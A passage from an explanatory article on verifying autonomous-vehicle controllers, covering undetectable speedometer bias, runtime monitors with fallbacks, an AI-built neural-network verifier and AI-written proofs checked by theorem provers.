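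Some errors also agree with the model. If the speedometer always reads 2% too low, each new reading follows from the last exactly as the model predicts, so the software needs a second instrument to detect the error. At a true speed of 50 km/h, a car travels about 1,390 metres in 100 seconds, and the distance calculated from the faulty speedometer would be 28 metres too short. Satellite positioning can detect a difference of that size on a straight road.

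A monitor could have caught the racing car's fault as well, since a nearby wall can't vanish between two scans a tenth of a second apart. But the car would then have needed another way to steer round the corner, or enough room to stop. A speed guard has an easier fallback, because when its model seems unreliable it can lower the target speed by a few km/h and let the car keep driving.

### What AI-written proofs could change

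AI is already speeding up work on verification. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University took two months to build the verifier Vibecheck with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It came second in the 2026 competition, solving 3,108 problems in the main part, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck.

Vibecheck is a program that AI wrote, so its users have to trust the code. A proof that AI writes for a theorem prover such as KeYmaera X requires less trust, because the prover checks every step. A mistake by the AI makes the proof fail rather than producing a false theorem. People would still have to read the theorem's statement and make sure it is what they want proved.

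Such proofs could narrow the gap in size. In the method of Teuber and colleagues, someone must supply a control envelope and an invariant, and the proof for the army's off-road vehicle took several months. If AI can do this work in days, engineers could produce proofs that cover steering, several lanes and many other cars. AI may also find better ways to split a large network into parts that a verifier can handle. It can't remove the worst case or check a property of camera images that nobody has managed to define.

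AI that writes proofs would narrow the gap between model and road only indirectly. Engineers often leave slopes, delays and uneven braking out of a model because including them makes the proof longer. If AI made proofs easier to write, engineers could include these details. AI could also compare driving records with the model and point out where they differ, but someone would first have to drive the car and record what happens. An AI-written proof for the racing car's hallway would have been just as wrong about the shiny surfaces.
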